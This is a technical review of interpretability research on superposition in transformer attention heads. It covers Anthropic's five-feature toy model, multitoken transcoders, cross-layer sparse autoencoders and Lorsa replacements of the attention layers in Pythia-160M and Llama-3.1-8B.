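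Researchers still cite the number of rules a model learns as a reason to suspect superposition. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* notes that its model learns skip-trigrams for 12,800 classes with eight heads of eight dimensions each. Those heads have 64 dimensions in total, too few to give each class its own. However, the heads all copy what they attend to, and Adler's calculation shows that one head can hold far more matches than it has dimensions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of crowding within heads than of features spread across them. Comparing the number of features with the number of heads is more reliable when researchers choose the features themselves, as Anthropic did in a 2024 toy model with five features and two heads.

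## Can five attention behaviours be packed into two heads?

Two heads can approximate five attentional features if the features rarely act at the same position and mostly write to different places. Anthropic showed this in January 2024 with a toy model in which the researchers fixed the five features in advance. The model does not compute where to attend, so it resembles real attention less than the skip-trigram models of 2023 do.

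### One matrix mixes everything

Each feature has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix, as if it had a head to itself. The researchers generated five random OV matrices and kept them fixed. For each training example, they filled the residual stream at several tokens with random numbers and drew a new random pattern for each feature. The patterns and OV matrices were highly sparse, so most of their entries were zero. The correct output adds up what the five features write and passes the total through a ReLU:

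$$y_t = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_s A^{(i)}_{ts}\,W^{(i)} x_s\Bigr)$$

Here $A^{(i)}_{ts}$ is the attention that feature $i$ pays from position $t$ to position $s$, and $W^{(i)}$ is its OV matrix.

The model has to match this output with only two heads. It receives the five patterns and learns a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns. Head $k$ gets the pattern $\sum_i M_{ki}A^{(i)}$ and the OV matrix $\sum_j M_{kj}W^{(j)}$, so the same ten numbers mix both. Multiplying out and adding the two heads gives the output before the ReLU:

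$$\sum_{i,j} (M^TM)_{ij}\,P_{ij}(t), \qquad P_{ij}(t) = \sum_s A^{(i)}_{ts}\,W^{(j)} x_s$$

The term $P_{ij}$ is the result of attending where feature $i$ attends and moving what feature $j$ moves. The five terms with $i=j$ are the signal, and the other 20 are interference. Each term's weight, $(M^TM)_{ij}$, is the dot product of columns $i$ and $j$ of $M$. Some interference is unavoidable, because a perfect copy would need all five columns to have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions.

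The 2022 toy network for ordinary superposition has the same structure. *Alternative models of superposition* writes it as $\text{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$, where $W$ is also a 2-by-5 matrix. When two features overlap in that network, one feature's strength affects the other's output, whereas in the attention model, one feature's OV matrix is applied with the other's attention pattern.

### Five evenly spaced vectors

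Anthropic plotted the five columns of $M$ as points in a plane and found a geometry "strongly reminiscent" of that of the 2022 network, which arranges five sparse features as a pentagon. Suppose, for illustration, that the columns form an exact pentagon of unit vectors. The overlaps are then 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between non-neighbours, as before.

Suppose also that each OV matrix writes to its own output coordinate, and would write a 1 there whichever token it reads. The table lists the five coordinates in order.

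| Features attending from this position | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Correct output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.69 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |

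When only feature 1 attends, the ReLU removes both −0.81 errors but leaves both 0.31 errors. The 2022 network could also remove the 0.31 errors by subtracting a constant before the ReLU. Anthropic's description of the attention model includes no such constant.

Any five unit vectors in a plane have at least as much total squared overlap as five arranged in a regular pentagon. The pentagon's advantage is that 87% of its total comes from negative overlaps, which the ReLU can remove.

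Even so, the pentagon is only slightly better than ignoring one feature. If exactly one feature attends at a time, giving two features their own heads and ignoring the other three has an average squared error of 0.60. Storing four features as two pairs of opposite vectors and ignoring the fifth has an error of 0.20, all of it from the fifth feature, because the ReLU removes the interference among the other four. The pentagon's error is 0.19, or 0.16 if its vectors are 8% shorter.

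These figures also depend on the moved values being positive. If the third OV matrix would write −1, an overlap of −0.81 turns it into +0.81, which passes through the ReLU. If positive and negative values are equally likely, negative overlaps are no better than positive ones, and the best-sized pentagon has an average error of 0.30, exactly the same as two heads that each serve one feature. Anthropic's note doesn't give the sign of its random numbers, but this calculation suggests that positive values were more common.

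### Why both kinds of sparsity matter

If feature $i$ attends to nothing from a position, all five terms that use its pattern are zero there. Sparse patterns therefore make it likely that only one feature is active at a time, and the pentagon works well in that case. When all five are active, each coordinate receives $1 + 2(0.31) - 2(0.81) = 0$, so the other features' terms cancel the correct output. Two heads that each served one feature would still get two of the five coordinates right.

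Even with sparse patterns, Anthropic tended to find no superposition when the OV matrices were dense, but didn't explain why. The formula suggests this is because the other four OV matrices still read from the attended token when only feature 1 attends. If the matrices are sparse, these four mostly write to coordinates where the correct output is zero, and the ReLU can remove the negative errors. If each matrix writes to 5% of the coordinates at random, a coordinate used by the first has only about a 19% chance of also receiving output from any of the other four.

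Dense matrices all write to every coordinate, so the ReLU receives only the sum of signal and interference. In the simplest case, all five matrices write 1 to the same coordinate. The correct output is 1, but the pentagon again gives 0, even with only one feature active. If the values instead vary randomly around zero, the interference has 1.5 times the variance of the signal.

When dense matrices write similar positive values, a simpler and better solution is to give all five features the same vector, of length 0.45, so that every overlap is 0.2. The output is then the average of what the five matrices would write, which is exactly 1 in this example. On a plot of $M$, the features would appear as a single point instead of a pentagon.

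### Attention without a softmax

He et al. cite the model as a direct demonstration of five attention units in superposition over two heads. The model shows that training can produce such an arrangement, but its heads can do things that real heads can't.

A pentagon needs columns that point in every direction, so some entries of $M$ must be negative. If the first column is $(1, 0)$, the third is $(-0.81, 0.59)$. When only the third feature attends to a token, the first head gives that token a weight of −0.81, which a softmax can't produce. Changing the OV matrices can't fully compensate, because positive weights confine all five pattern vectors to one quarter of the plane. Real heads can still cancel one another by writing opposite outputs, as in the schemes for sharing skip-trigrams, but they can't reproduce the pentagon's overlaps exactly.

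Real heads also combine attention rules differently, by adding their scores before the softmax. Suppose there are ten tokens, one rule gives token *a* a score of 6, another gives token *b* a score of 3, and all other scores are 0. If each rule has its own softmax and the two patterns are averaged, token *a* gets 51% of the attention and token *b* gets 35%. If one head adds the scores first, token *a* gets 93% and token *b* gets 5%. The stronger rule largely suppresses the weaker one, which can't happen when the patterns are mixed linearly after the softmax.

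The toy model's attention patterns are also random, so they don't depend on the contents of the residual stream. The model therefore has no QK circuit to interpret, and can't help explain rules such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B". Luger and colleagues would like to know how often real heads implement this kind of priority through competition within the softmax.

### Later models with a softmax

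The closest trained model with a softmax is the three-head one in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, which learns its own QK weights. Its inputs have six coordinates. The first task depends on coordinates 1 to 4 and the second on coordinates 3 to 6. Head $h$ contributes to task $n$ with weight $\mu_n^{(h)}$, and $\omega_S^{(h)}$ measures how strongly it prefers examples that resemble the new input on a group of coordinates $S$. After training, the weights satisfied

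$$\sum_{h=1}^{3} \mu_n^{(h)}\,\omega_S^{(h)} \approx \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if task } n \text{ uses the coordinates in } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like the entries of $M^TM$, this is a sum over heads, but here the unwanted terms cancel completely. One of the heads was a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second.

The paper calls this superposition, but three heads with clear roles can also do both tasks. One head handles the first task, another handles the second, and the third averages all the examples evenly and subtracts the result from both predictions. If the heads' attention preferences are weak, as they are in the trained models, this gives nearly the same predictions. The trained heads may be running a mixed-up version of this simple three-part algorithm, much like Anthropic's skip-trigram models.

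Other trained models with a softmax don't show a pentagon either. In the four-head model from *Gated Attention Blocks*, only one of the five rules was spread over several heads. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, the heads' average attention to the correct token levels off at around 0.8, and the paper offers this imperfect attention as preliminary evidence of superposition.

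Softmax also makes it harder for a head to be inactive, because its weights always sum to one, whereas Anthropic's sparse patterns can be all zeros at a position. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study the effect of this constraint in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. One token in each sequence carries a signal, the rest are noise, and the model must output the signal token by averaging its heads' outputs. Training first turns all the heads towards the average signal, and they specialise in different directions only later. A head that doesn't detect the signal in a given sequence still has to attend somewhere, so it adds noise.

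Sagitova and colleagues prove that the standard softmax is generally suboptimal for this task. Scaling a head's output can only partly help, because the scale is the same for every input. Normalising all the heads together, which lets an irrelevant head contribute almost nothing, achieves the lowest possible error. Heads in language models often use an attention sink that adds nothing to the output, but the heads in this study can't, because they copy tokens unchanged.

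In softmax models, a gate can remove interference much as the ReLU does. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) trains a single head with a linear readout to output which features are present in the relevant items of a list. The head's error grows rapidly as the number of features per value dimension rises from one to eight. Adding a gate that filters what the head reads brings the error close to that of a model trained with all irrelevant items removed. This is superposition within one head, but it confirms that features packed closely together are much easier to use when a nonlinearity can filter out the interference.

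Hsu and Xu prove an exact trade-off between the number of heads and the nonlinearity after them for a different task, deciding whether a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. With two bits, a single head outputs one vector for 00 and another for 11. For 01 and 10, its output is a weighted average of these two vectors, so it lies on the line between them. A linear classifier can't separate points in the middle of that line from both ends, however many dimensions the head has. Two heads can solve the two-bit problem if one computes AND and the other computes OR.

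For $n$ bits, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial used to read their output must be at least $n$. Six bits therefore need six heads with a linear readout, three with a quadratic one, or two with a cubic one. This bound is tight, so the number of heads a task needs can depend on the computation that follows them.

Adler's capacity theory covers the query-key matching that Anthropic's model omits, but its proofs leave out the OV circuits. The total key dimension must grow roughly in proportion to the number of matches divided by the width of the residual stream. If the model only added the heads' scores, many small heads would be equivalent to one large head, so the benefit of separate heads depends on a nonlinearity such as the softmax. Adler also found this benefit in experiments that added OV circuits and in a full one-layer transformer block with GPT-2 embeddings. These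 results explain why a layer might spread matches over several heads, but they don't show that it would overlap five features in two heads as Anthropic's model does.

By 2026, Luger and colleagues were unsure whether any of these toy models, including Anthropic's own, captured something that happens in real heads. They want to find a clear example in a language model first, then build a toy model that reproduces it. Anthropic's linear mixing has already helped with that search, because Jermyn and colleagues applied it to attention patterns from a real transformer.

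## Do learned features work better when they may draw on several heads?

In an 18-layer language model, features that can draw on several heads describe an attention layer much more compactly than features tied to one head. Jermyn and colleagues found in 2025 that single-head features usually needed two to four times the L0 (the number of active features) for the same error. They called this "a moderate update" towards attention superposition. Their caution makes sense because features with more freedom should fit better anyway, and a better fit doesn't show that the original model computes in the same way.

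### The wide replacement layer

The researchers first trained a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the original's outputs from the same inputs, hoping that each new head would be one attentional feature. *Gated Attention Blocks* did something similar for toy models. A layer with extra heads can still mix several jobs in one head or split one job across many, so training needs a penalty that favours giving each job its own head.

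They found a penalty with the theoretical properties they wanted. It charges each head

$$\bigl(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For a matrix made of ten perpendicular terms of strength 1, the norm is 10.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.75 and a layer carries out ten independent skip-trigrams, each with one term in each circuit. A single head for all ten has a penalty of $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$, while ten separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, or 10 in total, so the penalty favours separating them. An induction head that matches tokens along ten directions and copies along ten others also has a penalty of about 32. Replacing it with heads that have one term per circuit would require a head for every pairing of a matching direction with a copying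 direction. Those 100 heads would have a total penalty of 100, so the penalty favours keeping induction in one head. It would no longer favour separating the skip-trigrams if $\beta$ were $\tfrac12$, or keeping induction together if $\beta$ were 1.

The replacement layer learned some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think poor training is the most likely cause. Large numbers of heads were hard to run efficiently, the loss had many adjustable parts, and they had no single measure for comparing versions. They still think the approach could probably work, but they turned to simpler experiments that each address part of the problem.

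### How a multitoken transcoder works

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. Ordinary transcoders approximate MLPs one token position at a time. A multitoken transcoder reads the residual stream across a whole text and predicts what the attention layer writes at each position. It uses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can't explain why those heads attend where they do.

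Each feature $k$ works in three steps. An encoder checks every source token $s$ for the feature and gives it a strength $f_k(s)$. The transcoder then moves these strengths to other positions, using a pattern that it makes by mixing the patterns of the layer's heads. The mixing weights $\lambda_{kh}$, one for each head $h$, form the feature's head loading vector. At the destination $t$, a decoder multiplies the total that arrives by a fixed output direction $d_k$:

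$$f_k(s) = \text{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x_s + b_k), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_k \Bigl[\sum_s \Bigl(\sum_h \lambda_{kh}\, A^{(h)}_{ts}\Bigr) f_k(s)\Bigr]\, d_k$$

As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths. A second penalty, on negative values entering the ReLU, keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

Loadings can be negative, unlike softmax weights. Suppose a feature detects names. One head splits its attention equally between the right name and a wrong one, and another splits its attention equally between the same wrong name and the start marker. With loadings of 1 and −1, the mixed pattern gives 0.5 to the right name, 0 to the wrong name and −0.5 to the start marker. The start marker isn't a name, so the feature has no strength there and the negative weight has no effect. The feature therefore moves only the right name, even though neither head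 attends to that name alone.

Anthropic's toy model with five features and two heads combined patterns in the same way. Multiplying out its equation shows that each feature's OV matrix acts through a weighted sum of the two heads' patterns, where the weights are that feature's column of $M$. The transcoder's performance therefore indirectly tests whether real layers resemble the toy model.

Many of the 100,000 features in these transcoders had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. Features for induction drew mainly on heads already known to do induction. A common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. The researchers don't know what these features achieve, but suggest they might detect changes between tokens, similar to edge detectors for images.

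A feature from the SAEs in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives less information than a multitoken feature. It shows only where information arrives, and the heads behind it can vary from prompt to prompt. A multitoken feature also shows where the information comes from, and its loadings on the heads are the same for every prompt.

### Tying each feature to one head

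Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders that kept only the largest entry in each loading vector, so that a single head moved each feature. These typically needed two to four times as many active features as ordinary multitoken transcoders to reach the same error.

The restricted features were also much more likely to link tokens that seemed unrelated or that didn't fit the pattern in the feature's other examples. The name feature above suggests why, since with only the first head it would move the wrong name as strongly as the right one.

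The direction of the result was almost certain in advance, because every single-head transcoder is also an ordinary one in which all but one of the loadings are zero. With perfect training, the ordinary kind can't do worse. Only the size of the gap is informative, and the gap is large for so few extra parameters. In a layer with the 2017 sizes, a feature has 512 encoder weights and 512 decoder weights, and letting it use eight heads instead of one adds only seven loadings. But part of the gap may come from training, because a feature that starts on the wrong head may get little signal that another would be better.

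Redundant heads could also produce a gap of this size without any superposition. Suppose two induction heads do the same job. In one text, the first gives the right token 0.9 of its attention and the second gives it 0.5, and in another text these values are swapped. Their combined strength is 1.4 in both texts, and one feature with equal loadings on both heads reproduces it exactly. A feature restricted to the first head gives, at best, 1.66 in one text and 0.92 in the other. Reproducing the combined strength accurately with single-head features takes two, one per head, which doubles the L0 even though each head has one job and is easy to interpret alone.

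Language models do have backup of this kind. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "Aunt" with "Sally" after an earlier mention of Aunt Sally. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to prevent this completion. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

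The single-head comparison is therefore good evidence that behaviours are distributed across heads, since one interpretable feature often captures what several heads do. It is much weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense, which also requires more features than heads. Running the same comparison on a model whose heads are known to perform one function each would show how large a gap to expect without superposition.

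### When a sparser description is wrong

A replacement can also achieve a low L0 through a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. The layer needs two ReLUs per coordinate, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and a transcoder normally recovers them. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this example and produces the layer's whole output for it.

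The extra feature lowers L0 because one feature is active on the repeated example instead of three. It might add the first three inputs, subtract 2, apply a ReLU and write the result to all three outputs. For inputs of 1, 1 and 1, this correctly gives 1, 1 and 1. But if the third input falls to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.9, whereas the original layer would change only the third.

In Olah's example, an extra loss term largely solved the problem by making the transcoder respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. Jermyn and colleagues judged their transcoders by error, sparsity and readability, and a feature like the one above can score well on all three.

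A multitoken transcoder must use the model's real attention patterns, which limits its ability to learn mechanisms the model doesn't have. However, it can combine those patterns in any proportions, including differences between heads that no later layer computes. Ablation could test whether a feature really depends on two heads in the proportions of its loadings. If it does, removing either head from the original model should weaken the feature's effect by a predictable amount.

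### One dictionary for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features spread across layers by training SAEs on value vectors. They chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads, and joined the value vectors of all the heads in each layer. They trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10, and one on both. At the same normalised error, the joint SAE's L0 was roughly half the combined L0 of the two single-layer SAEs. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

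Persistence in the residual stream could have the same effect. A value vector is a linear function of the stream, and a feature such as "this token is Sally" can remain in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10. If 30 features are active at a token and both layers read all of them, two separate SAEs use 60 features in total and a joint SAE uses 30, even if the heads don't cooperate. Every token also has value vectors whether or not a head attends to it. The experiment therefore concerns what heads can read at a token, which may differ from what they move.

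Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already seen a similar effect with crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) compared a crosscoder for the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. The crosscoder was much sparser by total L0, because a shared feature counted once instead of once per layer. With a loss that penalized a feature for every layer it wrote to, the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute to match the SAEs.

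Most of the crosscoder's features changed direction substantially between layers, so the model seems to do more than passively copy them from one layer to the next. But Lindsey and colleagues caution that a feature that forms gradually might be produced in one layer and amplified in the next, which wouldn't be cross-layer superposition.

The error comparison for the value-vector SAEs is also hard to assess, because the researchers don't say how they normalised the errors. They combined the two single-layer errors by adding them and dividing by $\sqrt2$, which is correct for some normalisations. But if each error is a share of its layer's variance, and the two variances are equal, the combined error should be their average. Two errors of 0.2 should then combine to 0.2, but the formula gives 0.28, which would make the separate SAEs look about 40% worse.

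A dictionary that spans layers can also hide steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders that write to several layers, using a Boolean toy model with a known algorithm. The transcoders matched the model's behaviour but replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps, which common sparsity penalties can encourage. A joint SAE for layers 4 and 10 might similarly merge a feature with the result of a later step if the two usually occur together.

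Attention outputs are a better place to look for features that cross layers, because they depend on where heads attend and contain only what each layer adds. Jermyn and colleagues report that an SAE that shares features across several layers' outputs did somewhat better on error and sparsity than separate SAEs. They describe this as some evidence of cross-layer representations.

### Where a feature attends and what it moves

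Learning the rule for where a feature attends together with the rule for what it moves should help only if the two rules depend on each other in practice. If they were independent, researchers could find what the feature moves with an ordinary SAE and study the attention patterns separately.

In a first test, the researchers took features from an ordinary SAE and examined each one through the head that moved it most in a given text. Multitoken features looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers regarded as weak evidence of coupling. Each kind of feature had an advantage in this comparison. A multitoken feature could use several heads at once, but with fixed loadings, while an SAE feature could use only one head at a time but could switch heads from text to text.

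In a second test, they trained an SAE and a single-head transcoder side by side on the same texts, with a shared encoder that only the SAE's training changed. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder. Many attended too broadly or had several meanings. The shared-encoder transcoder did somewhat better than the ordinary one when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise, it did about as well or substantially worse.

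Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two rules are probably coupled. However, an encoder trained as an SAE has to represent everything in the residual stream, including much that the layer's heads never move, so it would waste features even if the rules were independent. An encoder trained only on what the heads read would be a fairer control.

A single head's weights don't couple the two rules, so any coupling could arise because certain features occur together in text or because different heads handle different kinds of content.

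### What the cluster sizes measure

The researchers grouped features by their head loadings using k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. The cluster sizes ranged smoothly, which suggests no sharp divide between narrow and wide features. The power law held as the researchers varied the number of clusters over many orders of magnitude. They worried that using only one layer had blurred two distinct types of feature, so they repeated the analysis with the two-layer value-vector SAE and got very similar results.

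But the size of a cluster only indirectly measures how many kinds of information its features move. A sparse dictionary tends to use more features for common behaviours than for rare ones, and a larger dictionary often splits the same behaviour into more features. A cluster might therefore be large just because its behaviour is common.

The two-layer version has a further weakness. Its SAE has no head loadings, so the researchers used the length of a feature's decoder vector for each head instead. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) show in *fmxcoders* that decoder lengths can be misleading in crosscoders. They scored how widely features were spread across eight layers, from 1 for a single layer to 8 for an equal spread. The average score was above 7 when they used decoder lengths, but only about 2 when they set each layer's input to zero in turn and measured how much the feature's activation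 changed.

A long decoder vector shows that a dictionary uses a feature to reconstruct a layer, but the feature's activation may hardly depend on that layer. The same could be true of heads in the value-vector SAE. A multitoken transcoder's loadings are more informative, because they determine how each feature moves between tokens.

### Later evidence

Multitoken transcoders have proved less useful for tracing whole circuits. Kamath and colleagues considered them for attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. They chose SAEs on the residual stream instead, because errors from replacing attention layers build up across layers until unexplained error dominates the graph.

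No one seems to have published a replication of the single-head comparison. The closest independent evidence comes from He et al., who rebuilt attention layers from thousands of small heads and found that about 25% of the small heads were spread over several original heads. One small head, which predicts "you", was split almost equally between two heads of Pythia-160M, but both of those heads perform induction, so redundancy could explain the split.

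Luger and colleagues suggest looking for a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, a case that redundancy couldn't explain. Each head would appear to have its own clear function when strongly active, so researchers would find the extra feature only by examining the heads together.

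## Can an attention layer be rebuilt from thousands of smaller heads?

Thousands of very narrow heads can reproduce most of an ordinary attention layer's output, with only a few dozen active at each token. In 2025, He et al. trained such replacements, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the narrow heads have clearer roles than the original heads, and about half of those in Pythia-160M draw on more than one original head. However, the narrow heads share their QK circuits in groups, so Lorsa is better at separating what heads move than where they attend.

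### The design

The OV circuit of an ordinary head in Pythia-160M can pass on up to 64 independent directions. A Lorsa head passes on only one. It reads each attended token along a direction $v_i$ and writes along a direction $w_i$:

$$z_i(t) = \sum_s A^{g(i)}_{ts}\,(v_i \cdot x_s), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i(t)\,w_i$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to, $A^{g(i)}$ is that group's attention pattern, and $z_i(t)$ is the head's strength at position $t$. Suppose the head gives "Sally" 0.8 of its attention, and the reading along $v_i$ is 5 for "Sally" and 0 for every other token. The head's strength is then $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, so it adds $4w_i$ to the output.

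At each token, the layer computes every head's strength and keeps only the $K$ strongest heads. Training minimises the squared difference between the sum of their outputs and the original layer's output. Multitoken transcoders also write along one direction per feature, but they reuse the original heads' attention patterns, whereas Lorsa learns its own.

| In each layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
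|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads that share one QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | about 95 | about 250 |

Sharing QK circuits among heads greatly reduces the number of weights in the layer. In Pythia-160M, a QK circuit needs two matrices of 64 by 768, so a Lorsa head with its own circuit would have 99,840 weights. When 64 heads share the circuit, this falls to 3,072 weights per head. He and colleagues found that the replacement became much less accurate when its QK circuits had fewer than 64 dimensions, or when it had fewer QK circuits than the original layer had heads.

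A group of 64 Lorsa heads has the same shape as one original head, with one QK circuit and 64 output directions. The replacement for a Pythia layer has 500 times as many heads as the original if each Lorsa head is counted separately, but only about eight times as many attention patterns. It therefore resembles an ordinary layer with about eight times as many heads, except that only 64 of its 6,000 output directions can be active at once.

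### What the small heads do

Among the Lorsa heads are cleaner and narrower versions of known types, including induction heads, successor heads and attention sinks.

In the version of their paper published at a 2026 machine learning conference, He and colleagues add "subtoken induction heads", which work with characters instead of whole tokens. A tokenizer might treat "Marion" as one token when it first appears and later split it into "M" and "arion". An ordinary induction head would find no earlier "M" token to match, but a subtoken induction head could still predict "arion".

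Llama-3.1-8B has a large family of Lorsa heads for arithmetic. To see what they respond to, He and colleagues plotted each head's activity over a grid of 100 by 100 possible sums. For the prompt "36 + 62 =", they describe six active heads:

| Number the head responds to | Condition |
|---|---|
| First | Between 27 and 43 |
| First | Ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| First | Ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| Second | Ends in 2 |
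| Second | Between 55 and 99 |
| Second | Between 38 and 63 |

No single head identifies either number, but together the six leave only one possibility for each. The only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6 is 36, and the only one from 55 to 63 that ends in 2 is 62. The heads bring this information to the position where the model answers, but they don't add the numbers.

The paper describes each arithmetic head as performing one "atomic operation", but the same head can follow different rules for different operations. The head for second numbers ending in 2 also responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division when it is 2. Another head doesn't respond in addition or subtraction, but does in multiplication when the second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60. A reader could describe the first head as doing one job, detecting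 a 2, or four related jobs.

Other Lorsa heads in Llama attend from all later tokens in the sentence to words on a single theme, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He et al. suggest that these heads keep the topic available so that the model predicts words that fit it.

To compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, GPT-4o described each head or feature from the eight texts that activated it most. GPT-4o then used the description to predict activity on four other texts that strongly activated it and four random ones. The predictions were about equally accurate for Lorsa heads and SAE features. Like Luger and colleagues' plots, this test could miss a job that activates a head only weakly.

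### Tracing small heads to the original ones

To find out which original heads a Lorsa head draws on, He and colleagues wrote each original head's output $O_j$ as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs:

$$O_j \approx \sum_i c_{ij}\,z_i w_i$$

The original heads and the Lorsa heads add up to nearly the same total, so the coefficients $c_{ij}$ for any one Lorsa head sum to about 1 over the original heads. Each coefficient can therefore serve as an original head's share of that Lorsa head. They averaged the shares over more than a million tokens, then counted the fewest original heads whose shares added up to more than 90%. In Pythia-160M, the results were as follows:

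| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

The proportions showed no clear trend across layers. The small induction head that predicts "you" belongs in the second row because it draws almost equally on two original heads.

These counts, from the appendix, put the share of units spread over several heads at about 50%, but the paper's main text gives about 25%. About 25% of units need exactly two heads and about 25% need three or more, so the main text may have used one of these shares by mistake or applied a stricter definition. The 25% figure apparently still appears in the 2026 version. The appendix is more reliable here because it defines what it counts.

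Even the appendix figure depends heavily on the 90% threshold. Suppose one of Pythia's 12 heads supplies 88% of a Lorsa head, and the other 11 supply about 1.1% each. The largest head and one other supply only 89.1%, so it takes three heads to reach 90%. This Lorsa head would therefore count as more widely spread than the "you" head, which two heads share equally.

Counting Lorsa heads also gives more weight to behaviours that Lorsa splits across many heads. A general induction head can copy thousands of tokens, but a Lorsa head has only one output direction, so the replacement needs many heads for induction. Suppose a layer has ten behaviours. Nine of them use one original head each and are split into ten Lorsa heads each, while induction uses two original heads and is split into 90 Lorsa heads. Half of the 180 Lorsa heads then draw on two original heads, although only one of the ten behaviours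 does.

Redundant heads could also raise the counts for induction. Using path patching, He and colleagues identified the model's five most prominent induction heads. Three of them are in layer 5, where a sparse replacement could merge their outputs. The units that draw on more than three heads are more promising places to look for the confirmed example of superposition that Luger and colleagues want.

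An experiment with the QK circuits shows how well a replacement can do without mixing the original heads' attention patterns:

| QK circuits of the Lorsa heads | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Start random, then train | 11.3% |
| Start as copies of the originals, then train | 11.2% |
| Remain copies of the originals | 12.4% |

With fixed copies, every Lorsa head has to use the attention pattern of a single original head. The error is about one percentage point higher, and He and colleagues conclude that the trained circuits capture information missing from the original ones. But the difference is small, so an approximate reconstruction doesn't need mixed attention patterns.

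This result is compatible with the much larger gap Jermyn and colleagues found, because they compared the number of active features needed to reach the same error. For example, if doubling the number of active heads reduced the error by a tenth, the version with fixed copies would need twice as many active heads to get from 12.4% to 11.2%.

In April 2025, He and colleagues wrote that Lorsa was better than SAEs at finding circuits, especially for features that several heads compute together. The revised 2026 abstract keeps the general claim but drops the part about features computed by several heads.

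### Attention patterns that still mix several jobs

Sharing QK circuits makes it uncertain whether researchers can understand each Lorsa head on its own, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a shared circuit attends to both the "1" at the start of a year and the first piece of a split word, and in one text gives them 0.6 and 0.4 of its attention. A Lorsa head that reads 10 from the "1" and 0 from the word piece then has a strength of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

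The researchers interpret a head by displaying how much each earlier token contributes to its strength. Here, the "1" contributes 6 and the word piece contributes nothing, so the head appears to be only about years. But if the word piece were removed and all the attention went to the "1", the head's strength would rise to 10, so its strength also depends on the word piece, which the display leaves out. A clean display therefore shows that a head moves one kind of information, but not that it has its own rule for where to attend.

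The error is also larger than the 11% of unexplained variance may suggest, because it is typically about a third as large as the typical variation in the layer's output ($\sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.33$).

SAEs trained on the same layers usually have lower errors, but their task is easier because they reconstruct the vector they receive, while Lorsa has to predict the layer's output from its input. The two methods tend to make large errors on the same tokens, and their errors often point in similar directions. He and colleagues suggest that both may miss very rare features or parts of the output that are not sparse or linear. If so, a better way of sharing attention patterns would not remove all the error.

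Lorsa also treats each layer separately, so it can't find a unit that spans two layers.

### Why so many learned heads are inactive

Most Lorsa heads are never used, so the number of working units in a Pythia layer is well below 6,000. Many features in SAEs trained on attention outputs are also never used, while well-configured SAEs of the same size for MLPs or the residual stream have few inactive features.

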